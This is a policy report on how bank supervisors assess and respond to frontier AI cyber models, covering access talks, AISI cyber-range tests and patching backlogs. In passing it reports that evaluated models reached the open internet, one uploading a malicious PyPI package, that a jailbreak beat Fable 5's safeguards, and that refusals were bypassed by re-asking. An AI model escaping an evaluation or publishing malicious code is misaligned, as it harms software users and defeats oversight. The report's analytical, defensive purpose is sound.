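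He also suggested that banks could learn more from the public cybersecurity authorities and from the behaviour of other banks, "especially those with access to Mythos", whose changing priorities might be informative. If a US bank with Mythos suddenly rushed to replace an old piece of software, a European bank that used the same software would have reason to check it. This evidence is second-hand and rather thin, because an outsider sees what the other bank decided to do, but not what the model found or how many attempts it took.

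Euro-area banks got a somewhat better account from an American bank. CPO Magazine reported that an unnamed US bank that had been testing Mythos was invited to brief them on some of its findings. The ECB held an industry event on 26 May to share good practices. In a letter to a member of the European Parliament, Buch (2026), chair of the Supervisory Board, listed this event among the ECB's responses, along with inspections, guidance and a scenario of AI-driven attacks that banks could use to test their plans. Buch does not say in the letter whether the ECB had access to Mythos or wanted it.

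On 25 June, the same day as Buch's letter, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, adopted a formal warning. *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026) calls for measures to give the EU and its member states "adequate and proportionate access" to new frontier models. It objects to arrangements that would favour certain institutions or countries, because such arrangements would fragment the single market in finance. If Anthropic had admitted only a few large French and German banks, for example, it would have widened access within the EU but increased this fragmentation.

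The ESRB came closer than the Bundesbank to asking for access for supervisors. It listed four areas in which frontier models weaken the financial sector's resilience, one of which was the authorities' own capability, including their ability to set suitable expectations and design stress tests. Its request on behalf of member states was broad enough to cover supervisors as well as banks. The ESRB's warning refers to an analytical note it had published that month, but cites no test by an EU body.

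The ECB followed in July with a letter requiring banks to submit plans by 31 October. At that point, restrictions still kept euro-area banks from accessing the most powerful models, according to TechCentral.ie's *ECB requires banks to submit AI cyber strategy by 31 October* (2026).

### How the EU's talks with Anthropic ended

The Commission was in contact with Anthropic before the Parliament took up the subject. Euro-area finance ministers discussed Mythos on 4 May. That night the economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, said Anthropic had briefed Commission representatives on the model's capabilities and risks. Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow* reported that Brussels wanted a way for European banks and companies to test their defences with it. Anthropic declined to attend a parliamentary hearing two days after the ministers' discussion,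 citing short notice. Thirty members of the Parliament wrote to the Commission in May asking for access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

OpenAI offered the European Commission one of its new models. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission would make sure it received Mythos "if needed" once its AI Office could enforce the EU's AI Act in August.

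ActuIA's *AI & Banks* (2026), citing the news site Crypto Briefing, described the talks as stalled on 22 May. That report concerned access for European banks, but the agreement that followed was for ENISA, which advises EU governments and companies on cybersecurity and does not supervise banks.

Anthropic and the Commission met in San Francisco on 29 May, and over that weekend the company told the Commission that it would give ENISA access to Project Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) first reported this on 1 June. ENISA had only an offer at that point, although some press reports counted it among the organisations that had received the model. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that an ENISA official confirmed the agency had no active access.

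The two sides still had to agree on terms. A source told Agence Europe, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, that the EU needed a framework to guarantee "secure access". Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, citing the Financial Times, reported that Europeans also worried about how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model. If an agency has a model search its software and the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer might be able to see the code and any flaws in it. The US export order interrupted the process in June, before the two sides had settled these questions.

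ENISA got access to Mythos 5 in September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and three months after the offer. Regnier confirmed on 10 September that the agency had access and was testing the model, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

OpenAI was much quicker. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had access within about a week, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, which faced the US government's objections in spring and its export order in June. ENISA also had an existing arrangement with OpenAI, from which it had already received GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026). Even so, ENISA's five-month wait was long,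 given that Anthropic expected rivals to match its model within a year.

The Commission has not said whether political pressure, or the AI Act powers that took effect on 2 August, influenced the result. Anthropic made its offer two months before those powers began, so they cannot fully explain the result, though they may have helped settle the terms.

ENISA's permitted uses of the model are also uncertain. Techzine reported that the agency's access is explicitly for defensive use only. If so, ENISA may not be free to test the model's capabilities or safeguards, although The Next Web treated the agreement as an example of a public authority checking a developer's claims. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has disclosed which configuration ENISA is using. The agency does not have the later Mythos 5.1.

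The Commission and ENISA are working on a more permanent arrangement, a European plan for access to advanced models. It includes a secure testing platform, which they are building with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, and expect to finish by the end of 2026. One reason to want such a platform is that models can reach the open internet when evaluations are badly configured. Anthropic disclosed the day before Regnier's announcement that this had happened with four of its models. One of them, Mythos 5, had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software.

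There is no public sign that the ECB has obtained Mythos, or that ENISA's tests have produced anything bank supervisors can use. No euro-area bank has announced that it has the model. OpenAI was offering its GPT-5.5 security model to banks in Europe by June, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI offers UK's biggest banks access to its GPT-5.5 cybersecurity model* (2026), which cites the BBC. Some banks in Britain and the euro area may have quietly obtained Mythos since October, when Anthropic reorganised its verification scheme and made it easier to apply.

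### Canada

Canadian authorities were among the first to act. On Friday 10 April, three days after Anthropic's announcement, officials from the finance ministry and the Bank of Canada discussed Mythos with bank executives at a meeting about cybersecurity. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) supervises Canada's banks and insurers.

On 29 April, OSFI emailed the chief technology, information security and risk officers of banks and insurers. Models "such as Anthropic Claude Mythos", which had prompted the email, "significantly compress the timeframe for effective risk mitigation", OSFI wrote. An accompanying bulletin listed practices to help institutions find and fix weaknesses faster.

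The public learned of the email only in July, after Reuters obtained it with a request under Canada's Access to Information Act. Stanciuc (2026), in *Canada's banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*, notes that regulators usually refer to "emerging technologies" rather than name a product. The government blacked out parts of the text before releasing it, so some of OSFI's recommendations remain secret. Still, OSFI's examiners, unlike their US counterparts, can check what a bank did against a written warning.

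The basis for OSFI's claim is not public. The passages reporters quoted mention no test of the model, and nothing suggests that OSFI had used it. By 29 April OSFI could have read Anthropic's reports and AISI's evaluation, and it may have heard more from banks or other authorities. It most likely relied on such second-hand evidence, but the redacted passages might show otherwise.

That was enough for a general warning that institutions had less time to fix flaws. The quoted passages give no number, so a bank that normally installs critical patches in 30 days cannot tell from them whether it should now take 10 days or two.

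Less is known about access in Canada than in Britain or the euro area. OpenAI was reportedly offering its security model to Canadian banks in June. It is not publicly known whether any of them had access to Mythos, although one could have been among the Glasswing members that Anthropic declined to name.

### Access compared

The table gives the latest date for which there is public evidence, so a bank or authority may have gained access since. "None known" means that there is no public evidence of access, not that a refusal has been confirmed.

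| Country or area | Warning (2026) | Bank supervisor's access to Mythos | Banks' access | Public tester's access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7 April: Bessent and Powell meet bank chiefs | Fed still seeking it, 15 July | JPMorganChase a named partner, 7 April; other US banks reported | Government took part in testing Fable 5 before its launch on 9 June |
| Britain | 15 April: ministers' open letter to businesses | None known, July | Mainly UK arms of US lenders, mid-July; GPT-5.5 Cyber opened to nine large banks, early June | AISI tested Mythos Preview in April; reportedly no Mythos 5.1, September |
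| Euro area | April: ECB questions banks; 13 May: Elderson interview | None known, September | No Mythos, 13 May; restrictions still in place, 8 July; OpenAI model on offer, June | ENISA testing Mythos 5, 10 September, reportedly for defensive use only |
| Canada | 29 April: OSFI email | None known, July | Mythos: none known, July; OpenAI model reportedly on offer, June | None known, July |

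## What a supervisor can learn about a model without running it

Canada's OSFI and the ECB both told banks in spring to fix software flaws faster because of models like Mythos Preview, and neither mentioned having tested one. A supervisor that hasn't tested a model can still learn a good deal about it by reading the developer's reports and the results from public institutes, questioning firms that use the model, tracking the number of newly found flaws, running a weaker model that anyone can download, and studying real attacks.

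### The developer's system card

A developer usually releases a new model with a system card, a document describing how it tested the model's abilities and safeguards and what it found. The developer has every version of the model and can switch the safeguards off, so its account is often the only detailed one on launch day.

A system card can contain admissions that hurt the developer commercially. OpenAI's card of 17 November rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of the company's own risk scale, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by building working attacks on unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI offers the version with fewer refusals only to approved security users, which means fewer customers. But the rating is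 also good publicity, as Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview were.

The developer chooses the tests, and a reader cannot tell which ones it left out. A published score may also be weaker evidence than it seems. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which models attack known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine used in the Chrome browser. OpenAI was concerned that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a private version with 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better on these than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. The private test is probably better evidence, but outsiders cannot repeat it.

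Scores near the maximum also hide differences between models. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found that such scores had confused early comparisons of Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, including some newer and harder ones, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, but Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was much better at building exploits. Epoch AI was less sure that it was much better at finding flaws.

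### AISI's tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

A public institute such as AISI has no product to sell and can choose its own tasks. AISI gave Mythos Preview two kinds of test in April. In the first, the model had to break into small target systems and retrieve hidden text. It succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI ran each task about five times, with up to 50 million tokens per run (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

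The second kind used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for measuring how far a model can carry an attack. One range, called The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps across them. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. AISI stopped each run at 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, so a higher limit would probably have produced better results.

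The other range, Cooling Tower, involves the computers that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and did not complete the range, so AISI drew no conclusion about the model's skill with industrial systems.

AISI concluded that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own once given network access. AISI did not extend this conclusion to well-defended systems, because the test ranges had no defenders and few defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

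A follow-up, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, added results for GPT-5.5, which solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI had also received a newer version of Mythos Preview. This version solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

According to Epoch AI, Project Glasswing's partners received the stronger version on 7 April. If so, AISI's first report described a weaker model than the one already in use, and British ministers relied on that report in their open letter to businesses. The right figures would only have strengthened their warning. But AISI could test only what Anthropic supplied, and the report's readers had no reason to suspect that a stronger version existed.

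AISI also estimates the length of task that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, whereas the previous November it had estimated 8 months. METR, a research non-profit, found a similar pace for software tasks in general. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded AISI's trend, but it is unclear by how much, because AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

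### How much ten runs can show

A model's true success rate is the share of attempts it would complete if an evaluator repeated the test thousands of times. Ten runs give only a rough estimate.

Suppose a model succeeds in three of ten attempts. Its estimated success rate is 30%, and the Wilson interval, a standard calculation, gives a range of roughly 11% to 60% at 95% confidence. Ranges calculated this way contain the true rate about 19 times out of 20.

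A model that fails all ten runs could still have a true success rate of about 26%. At that rate, it has a 74% chance of failing any one run and about a 5% chance (0.74 to the tenth power) of failing all ten. The usual standard rules out a rate only if it would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to AISI's counts. Epoch AI supplies the figure for the other models on Cooling Tower.

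| Model | Range | Attempts solved | True rates that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Other models | Cooling Tower | 0 of 10 | 0% to 26% |

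GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview have identical scores on The Last Ones, but one could easily be twice as reliable as the other. The counts also don't prove that Mythos Preview improved between versions. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, two sets of ten runs would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The newer version probably was better, since it also solved Cooling Tower, but the ranges for the two versions' success rates on that test, 11% to 60% and 0% to 26%, overlap too. The average number of steps completed is more informative than the number of complete attacks because it also counts progress in failed runs.

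A supervisor deciding whether to warn banks should look at the low end of the success rates. An attacker with an 11% chance per attempt has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, if the failures do not alert anyone. AISI's test ranges had no defenders to alert, so its tests could not measure how many attempts a real attacker would get.

These intervals reflect only chance variation between runs of the same test. All ten runs on The Last Ones used the same simulated network. More runs would narrow the range of 11% to 60%, but they would not show how the model performs on other networks, and a bank supervisor is responsible for many.

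### Firms that use the model

Firms with defensive access can report what a model did on real software, and Epoch AI collected several such reports. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new types of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's intrusion testing in under three weeks. The company also used OpenAI's models, so it is unclear how much of this work Mythos Preview did.

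Anthropic chose these firms, the firms chose what to publish, and some of them sell security products. Results were less impressive for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, where Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more than earlier tools had.

Curl is among the most heavily checked programs, and its developers had reportedly already used several AI scanners on it, so the model may have found little because few flaws remained. A supervisor would have the same difficulty interpreting a bank's report that it found no serious flaws. The bank's software might have none, or its staff might have used the model on the wrong systems or spent too little on the search. The supervisor would need to know at least which systems the bank searched, how much it spent and what its older tools had already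 found.

Supervisors can learn more than the public because they can question banks in confidence. But a bank without access to the model has no findings to report, and in July most large British banks still had no access.

### Counts of newly found flaws

Software companies publish many of the flaws they fix, so anyone can count them. Epoch AI looked at 21 organisations and found that the number of flaws rated high or critical was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May.

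The increase coincided with the release of Mythos Preview, but also with a surge in spending. Anthropic was subsidising the search for flaws through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI was funding similar work. With the same funding, older models might have found many of the same flaws. The security startup AISLE claimed that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because recognising a flaw is usually easier than finding it among millions of lines of code.

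It also matters whether a count covers candidate, reviewed or published flaws. On 22 May Anthropic said the model had found 23,019 "candidate" flaws in open-source software, but human reviewers had assessed fewer than a tenth of that number by then. The developer or software company decides when to publish a flaw, often after fixing it, so official counts lag behind discoveries.

Such figures are good evidence of how much repair work banks face. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel project alone fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month this autumn. A bank that runs Linux has to deal with those patches whichever model found the flaws. The figures are much weaker evidence of how well an attacker could use the model, because an attacker needs only a few flaws and has to turn them into a working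 attack.

### Models that anyone can run

Tests of open-weight models are the only evidence discussed here that a supervisor controls itself. Anyone can download such a model's parameters and run it, so the supervisor needs no permission. It can choose the tasks, repeat them as often as it likes and build a mock bank network for the tests.

However, open-weight models trail the best models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models with closed models, which users can reach only through the developer. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched February's Opus 4.6 on small tasks and the previous November's Opus 4.5 on cyber ranges. This gap of 4 to 7 months was narrower than the gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI considered the range result weaker evidence because it had fewer ranges than small tasks.

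Testing an open model and adding a few months of progress could badly underestimate a restricted model's capabilities. AISI warned that its figures do not predict whether open models will match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos Preview produced about 90 times as many working exploits as Opus 4.6. A supervisor that tested a model as good as Opus 4.6 this spring would have had little reason to expect such a large increase.

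An open model's results show the least that criminals can do with AI, since they can download the same model and run it cheaply. AISI put the cost of a full range attempt at about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, against $85 for the two Opus models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI got past the refusals by asking again. A supervisor can't learn anything about a closed model's safeguards from these tests.

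### Real attacks

Real incidents show what attackers achieve against live systems with active defenders. But incidents are slow to appear, and both victims and attackers have reasons to hide them.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software companies issued record numbers of patches in the summer, but that officials had not seen a comparable rise in attacks by late September. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency said that none of the weaknesses exploited were new. Attackers were combining automated hacking software with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. Their activity was easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that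 this might change.

These incidents mostly involve models that are easy to get, so they are weak evidence of what a criminal could do with Mythos. By November, the later attacks had shown that the quiet summer was not proof that the spring warnings were exaggerated, but they did not confirm what Anthropic said about Mythos.

### The Governor's letter of 9 July

Bailey (2026) is a public reply to Meg Hillier, chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, who had asked about frontier AI and cybersecurity. It describes how the Bank of England had put such evidence together.

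Bailey wrote that frontier models had shown in tests that they could plan and carry out attacks by themselves. Mythos was the first to reach this level, but GPT-5.5 had also made a "step change". He said firms should not treat the technology as a minor extension of the existing threat, because it might change the speed, scale and economics of attacks. He also argued that the number of newly found flaws could cause trouble even if nobody exploited them, because banks would have to install patches faster and more often, and a rushed change can cause an outage.

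The second argument stands on firmer ground. It needs only evidence that firms are finding and fixing more flaws, which the public counts provide. The first depends on whether success in a simulation carries over to a real bank, and here Bailey was careful:

- Success in simulations did not show that models could reliably attack well-defended real targets.
- Other evidence suggested that models still struggled to operate reliably, persistently and covertly in demanding conditions.
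- The models could be expensive to use at scale, which might hold back poorer attackers.
- Developers restricted the most powerful versions to trusted partners.
- So far, people seemed to have used the models mainly to find and repair flaws.

Bailey added that these limits might not last. Safeguards were not always reliable, and experts expected similar abilities to spread, including to open-weight models.

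His footnotes for the capability claims cite AISI's April evaluation of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's count of 23,019 candidate flaws, a figure he said the company "claimed". He also said the Bank had drawn on its supervision of individual firms and on contact with AI providers, AISI and the NCSC. He did not identify the "other evidence" on covert operation, and he could not publish what the Bank had learned from individual firms. He described no test of a frontier model by the Bank's own staff.

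Readers can therefore check only part of the argument. AISI's results support the first caveat almost word for word. The second is harder to assess because the ranges in AISI's published tests had no defenders for a model to evade.

### The caveats after AISI's December tests

AISI meant its next range, Zero Energy, to be much harder. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. AISI explains in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that Zero Energy, unlike the earlier ranges, had no deliberate way in.

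AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, describes a test in which models tried to take control of research systems by recovering a stored form of the administrator's password. The models started on an attacker's machine with a network connection but no login, and were given only the objective. AISI had switched off their safeguards. It reported that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

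*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. By the method used above for ten failures, 12 successes in a row are consistent with a true success rate of at least 78%, and 11 with at least 76%. These results are much firmer than those from April, though they too come from a single simulated network.

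The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Headlines about five hours and $50 referred to the fastest run.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI misconfigured a router, which let a model disguise its connections as coming from inside the network. The model could then reach protected internal machines without first breaking into the outer ones. The test in effect simulated an attacker who already had a foothold inside the network, and it is unclear how often the models would have succeeded from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.

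The simulation differed from a real company in other ways. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it did not work well in the simulation. The machines lacked patches issued from September onwards. Automated security software was running, but no security team was watching or responding. The network was also small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the old software that accumulates in a large organisation. A smaller network has less to search but also fewer weak points, so this could have made the task easier or harder.

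How did Bailey's five caveats hold up?

The point about well-defended targets is weaker than it was in July, because two models can now defeat a network built to good standards, at least when they start with a foothold and nobody is watching. But *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, found that GPT-6 Astra, one of the two models, consistently exploited serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two evaluators may have meant different things by "hardened", or the router mistake may explain the difference. A supervisor who had read only one of the reports would have been too confident in its findings.

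The caveat about covert operation still applies. AISI did not test whether the models could avoid a security team. Irregular measured evasion, but GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. The attacks the NCSC described in November were also noisy.

Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. Many criminal groups can afford $168, and the NCSC listed low cost as one attraction of the tools already in use. An attacker might need many more attempts against a real company, but only a very large number would cost enough to be a serious deterrent.

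The caveat about access still holds for the strongest versions, which developers restrict, but it is less reassuring now that attackers are doing damage with open models. Bailey's statement about mainly positive use was reasonable when written, but the NCSC's report of 24 November has made it out of date.

Bailey had said that further progress could quickly narrow the remaining limits, and it did. Access in July would not have kept the caveats from becoming outdated, because OpenAI did not release GPT-6 Astra until September. But a supervisor that relied on public reports had to wait until December for AISI's results on Zero Energy.

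### Enough for a warning

A supervisor that only wants to tell banks to prepare has a fairly strong case for relying on second-hand evidence, because the sources have different weaknesses and mostly agree. Anthropic has an interest in making its model sound important, but AISI, which does not, also found a large improvement. Epoch AI checked whether the claims were hype and concluded that, for building exploits, they were not.

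A supervisor can also issue a warning without a precise measurement. Bailey's advice to banks would have been much the same if the true success rate on The Last Ones had been 15% or 55%. The NCSC says ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it has seen, so the basic advice does not depend on the best model's exact capability. After the Zero Energy result, the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC) for organisations generally.

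However, the sources are less independent than they look. AISI tests a restricted model only with the developer's cooperation, and the partner companies use the model on the developer's terms. Bailey's letter relied on AISI and Anthropic. Treating the ministers' letter, the AISI report and Bailey's letter as three separate confirmations would count some of the same evidence more than once.

The evidence is also too general for many of the decisions a supervisor makes about a single bank. AISI's ranges do not contain a bank's payment software, its decades-old systems or its connections to suppliers. Results varied widely between Mozilla's software and curl, and a supervisor cannot predict from either what Mythos would find at a particular bank. More reports about other networks would not solve this, but if the bank has searched its own code with the model, the supervisor can learn something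 from the findings.

AISI's capability tests could not show whether the safeguards hold, because AISI had switched them off. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI told The Guardian it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for broader access. A supervisor who has not tried to get past those safeguards is relying on the company or on another tester. The jailbreak of Fable 5 in June showed that even a long test can miss something. Anthropic said the jailbreak revealed only minor flaws, but a supervisor could not check that statement.

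An outsider also cannot establish that a developer has disclosed everything relevant. AISI's results can confirm or contradict a particular claim, but only for the version and abilities it tested. OpenAI volunteered that its model might have seen the answers to ExploitBench. If the company had published only the perfect score, a supervisor would have had little chance of noticing the problem.

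## Examining banks when the model cannot be tested

By the summer, bank supervisors had enough evidence to warn banks about models like Mythos Preview, but they could not predict how such a model would affect a particular bank. An examiner who has never run the model can still inspect a bank to find out how quickly it and its suppliers repair software flaws, and how long it would take to restore its systems after an attack.

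Most of this is ordinary supervisory work that would be worth doing without any AI. Banks need the pressure partly because private firms have limited incentives to manage cyber risk well, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an International Monetary Fund note (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026). If an attack stops a bank's payments, other banks and their customers bear some of the losses, so a bank that considers only its own losses will spend too little on prevention.

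To judge a bank's defences, however, the examiner has to assume how fast attackers will move, and that depends on the model.

### The British statement and the ECB's letter

On 15 May the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury issued a joint statement to British financial firms. They wrote that frontier models were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve" in cybersecurity, faster and more cheaply. They cited no test for this claim, which was bolder than anything in Bailey's letter eight weeks later.

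The three authorities wanted boards to understand the risk well enough to set a direction, and to reconsider spending on old systems that vendors no longer support. Firms should be able to sort and fix flaws faster and in greater numbers, using automation where appropriate. They should know which outside software they depend on, including open-source components, and be able to recover quickly. The authorities also suggested that firms check their insurance.

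According to a footnote, the statement is "not intended to introduce new expectations". It relies on existing rules, which require British firms to prepare for "severe but plausible" disruption. Bailey told Hillier in July that frontier AI raises the bar for what counts as severe but plausible, because attacks are likely to become faster and more complex. A bank's obligations can therefore grow without a rule change. But a bank and its examiner may disagree about what is plausible, and neither can test the model to resolve the disagreement.

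On 7 July, the ECB told the chief executives of the largest euro-area banks to submit action plans by 31 October (Buch 2026, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*). Each plan had to set out specific measures, the money and staff for them, the people responsible and the dates. Each bank was to send its plan to its Joint Supervisory Team, the ECB and national examiners who monitor that bank all year.

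Buch named faster patching, better detection of intruders and checks on suppliers as the short-term priorities. She also told banks to deal promptly with weaknesses that examiners had already found, for example in on-site inspections or the ECB's 2024 cyber stress test. Those weaknesses are a sensible place to start when nobody can test the model, because examiners already have evidence of them.

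The ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027 so that banks' technology staff could spend more time on repairs. The delay meant going without some information about banks for five months. The ECB also offered to consider changes to inspections case by case, and promised to compare banks' plans and share its conclusions with them.

The *ESA statement on frontier AI models* (2026), also from July, took a similar approach for the wider financial sector. The European Supervisory Authorities, three EU bodies that coordinate national supervisors of banking, insurance and securities markets, listed measures that firms could take under existing law.

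Buch's letter contains no deadline for installing a patch. If one bank promised to install critical patches within 15 days and another within three days, both would have answered the letter, and the supervisory teams would have to decide whether 15 days was good enough.

### From the inventory to the recovery exercise

The examination begins with an inventory, because a bank cannot repair software it does not know it has. Under the annex to Buch's letter, the inventory should cover third-party software and open-source components, with particular attention to systems exposed to the internet. An examiner can test it without knowing anything about Mythos, by naming a common open-source component and asking which of the bank's systems contain it. A well-run bank might answer within the hour, while a badly run one would have to ask every development team.

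Next, the examiner checks a sample of patches to see how quickly the bank applied them. The bank also needs a procedure for emergency changes that does not itself cause outages, which Buch listed separately.

Elderson warned in May that models could work backwards from a patch to the flaw it fixes. If that takes an attacker two days, a bank that patches in ten days is exposed for eight, but if it takes three weeks, the bank has time to spare. An examiner who cannot test the model cannot tell from the bank's records how long it would take. A supervisor with evaluation access could give the model a set of recent patches for software that banks use and measure how long it takes to build working attacks.

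A bank cannot patch its suppliers' code, so the examiner reads its contracts with them. The ECB wants those contracts to provide for rapid repairs and wants banks to check whether their suppliers are prepared for flaws to be discovered faster. The bank remains fully accountable for outsourced services. Financial authorities can oversee a few very large suppliers directly, but a bank's examiner normally sees only the bank's side of the relationship. A supplier that used Mythos on its own product may know how many serious flaws remain, but the examiner would have to rely on what the supplier chose to tell the bank.

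The last test is a recovery exercise, in which the bank assumes that an attacker has disabled or corrupted important systems and its staff try to restore them. Buch suggested exercises with attacks that move very fast, exploit unknown flaws in many systems at once, or come through a supplier. She also told banks to assume that attackers will get past the outer defences, and to divide their networks so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest.

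The Bank of England is considering whether to set higher expectations for the systems that matter most to the country. Bailey's two examples were a "bare metal rebuild", in which a bank would reinstall a system from scratch on clean machines in an isolated environment, and a "stand-in facility", which would provide a minimum service while the main system was down.

Recovery exercises depend less on knowledge of the model than anything else an examiner checks, because they assume the attack has succeeded. A bank that can rebuild its payment system in a day can do so whether the attacker was a person or a machine. The designers still have to decide how much fails at once. Bailey wrote that future tests would probably need to give more weight to disruption at many firms at once, including through shared technology suppliers. A bank that plans to use a contractor's specialists in an emergency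 would pass an exercise that tested it alone, but might fail if ten other banks needed the same specialists that week.

After these checks, the examiner writes up the findings. A bank's own records are enough to show that it missed its patching deadline, but not that the deadline was too long.

### How many flaws to assume

Suppose a bank can repair 60 flaws a week and normally learns of 40. If AI models raise the number it learns of to 200, its backlog grows by 140 every week.

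These numbers, including the jump from 40 to 200, are invented. Epoch AI's count of serious flaws is a rough guide to a real increase, and in May it was about 3.6 times its 2025 level. With the same increase, the bank would learn of about 145 flaws a week. In the table, the bank keeps repairing 60 flaws a week, starts with no backlog, and handles flaws in the order they arrive.

| New flaws a week | Weekly growth in backlog | Backlog after 10 weeks | Wait for a flaw reported then |
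|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | None | None | Under a week |
| 80 | 20 | 200 | 3 weeks |
| 145 | 85 | 850 | 14 weeks |
| 200 | 140 | 1,400 | 23 weeks |

If 200 flaws were reported each week, the bank would have 280 waiting after two weeks. A newly reported flaw would then wait nearly five weeks, which would break a 30-day deadline. An examiner who visited in the first days of the surge would still see an excellent record.

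The examiner therefore has to know which rate to assume. The bank's own logs, which the examiner can read without access to Mythos, show the rate so far, but not what it will be when the next model comes out or when more software suppliers start using it.

The duration matters as much as the rate. If 200 flaws a week arrived for eight weeks and the rate then fell back to 40, the bank would have a backlog of 1,120. With spare capacity of 20 a week, clearing the backlog would take 56 weeks, though temporary staff could shorten that considerably. If the higher rate were permanent, the bank would need to more than triple its capacity, which probably means automating much of the testing and replacing old systems that are slow to patch.

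In practice, a bank would repair the most serious flaws first. If only one in ten were serious, it would face 20 serious flaws a week even at the highest rate, and could fix them all promptly while the minor ones waited. However, Mythos Preview took over Linux machines by combining several flaws. If a model can often do this, some of the 1,380 or so minor flaws waiting for repair are dangerous. The bank could not tell which ones from its records, but running the model on its systems might help identify them.

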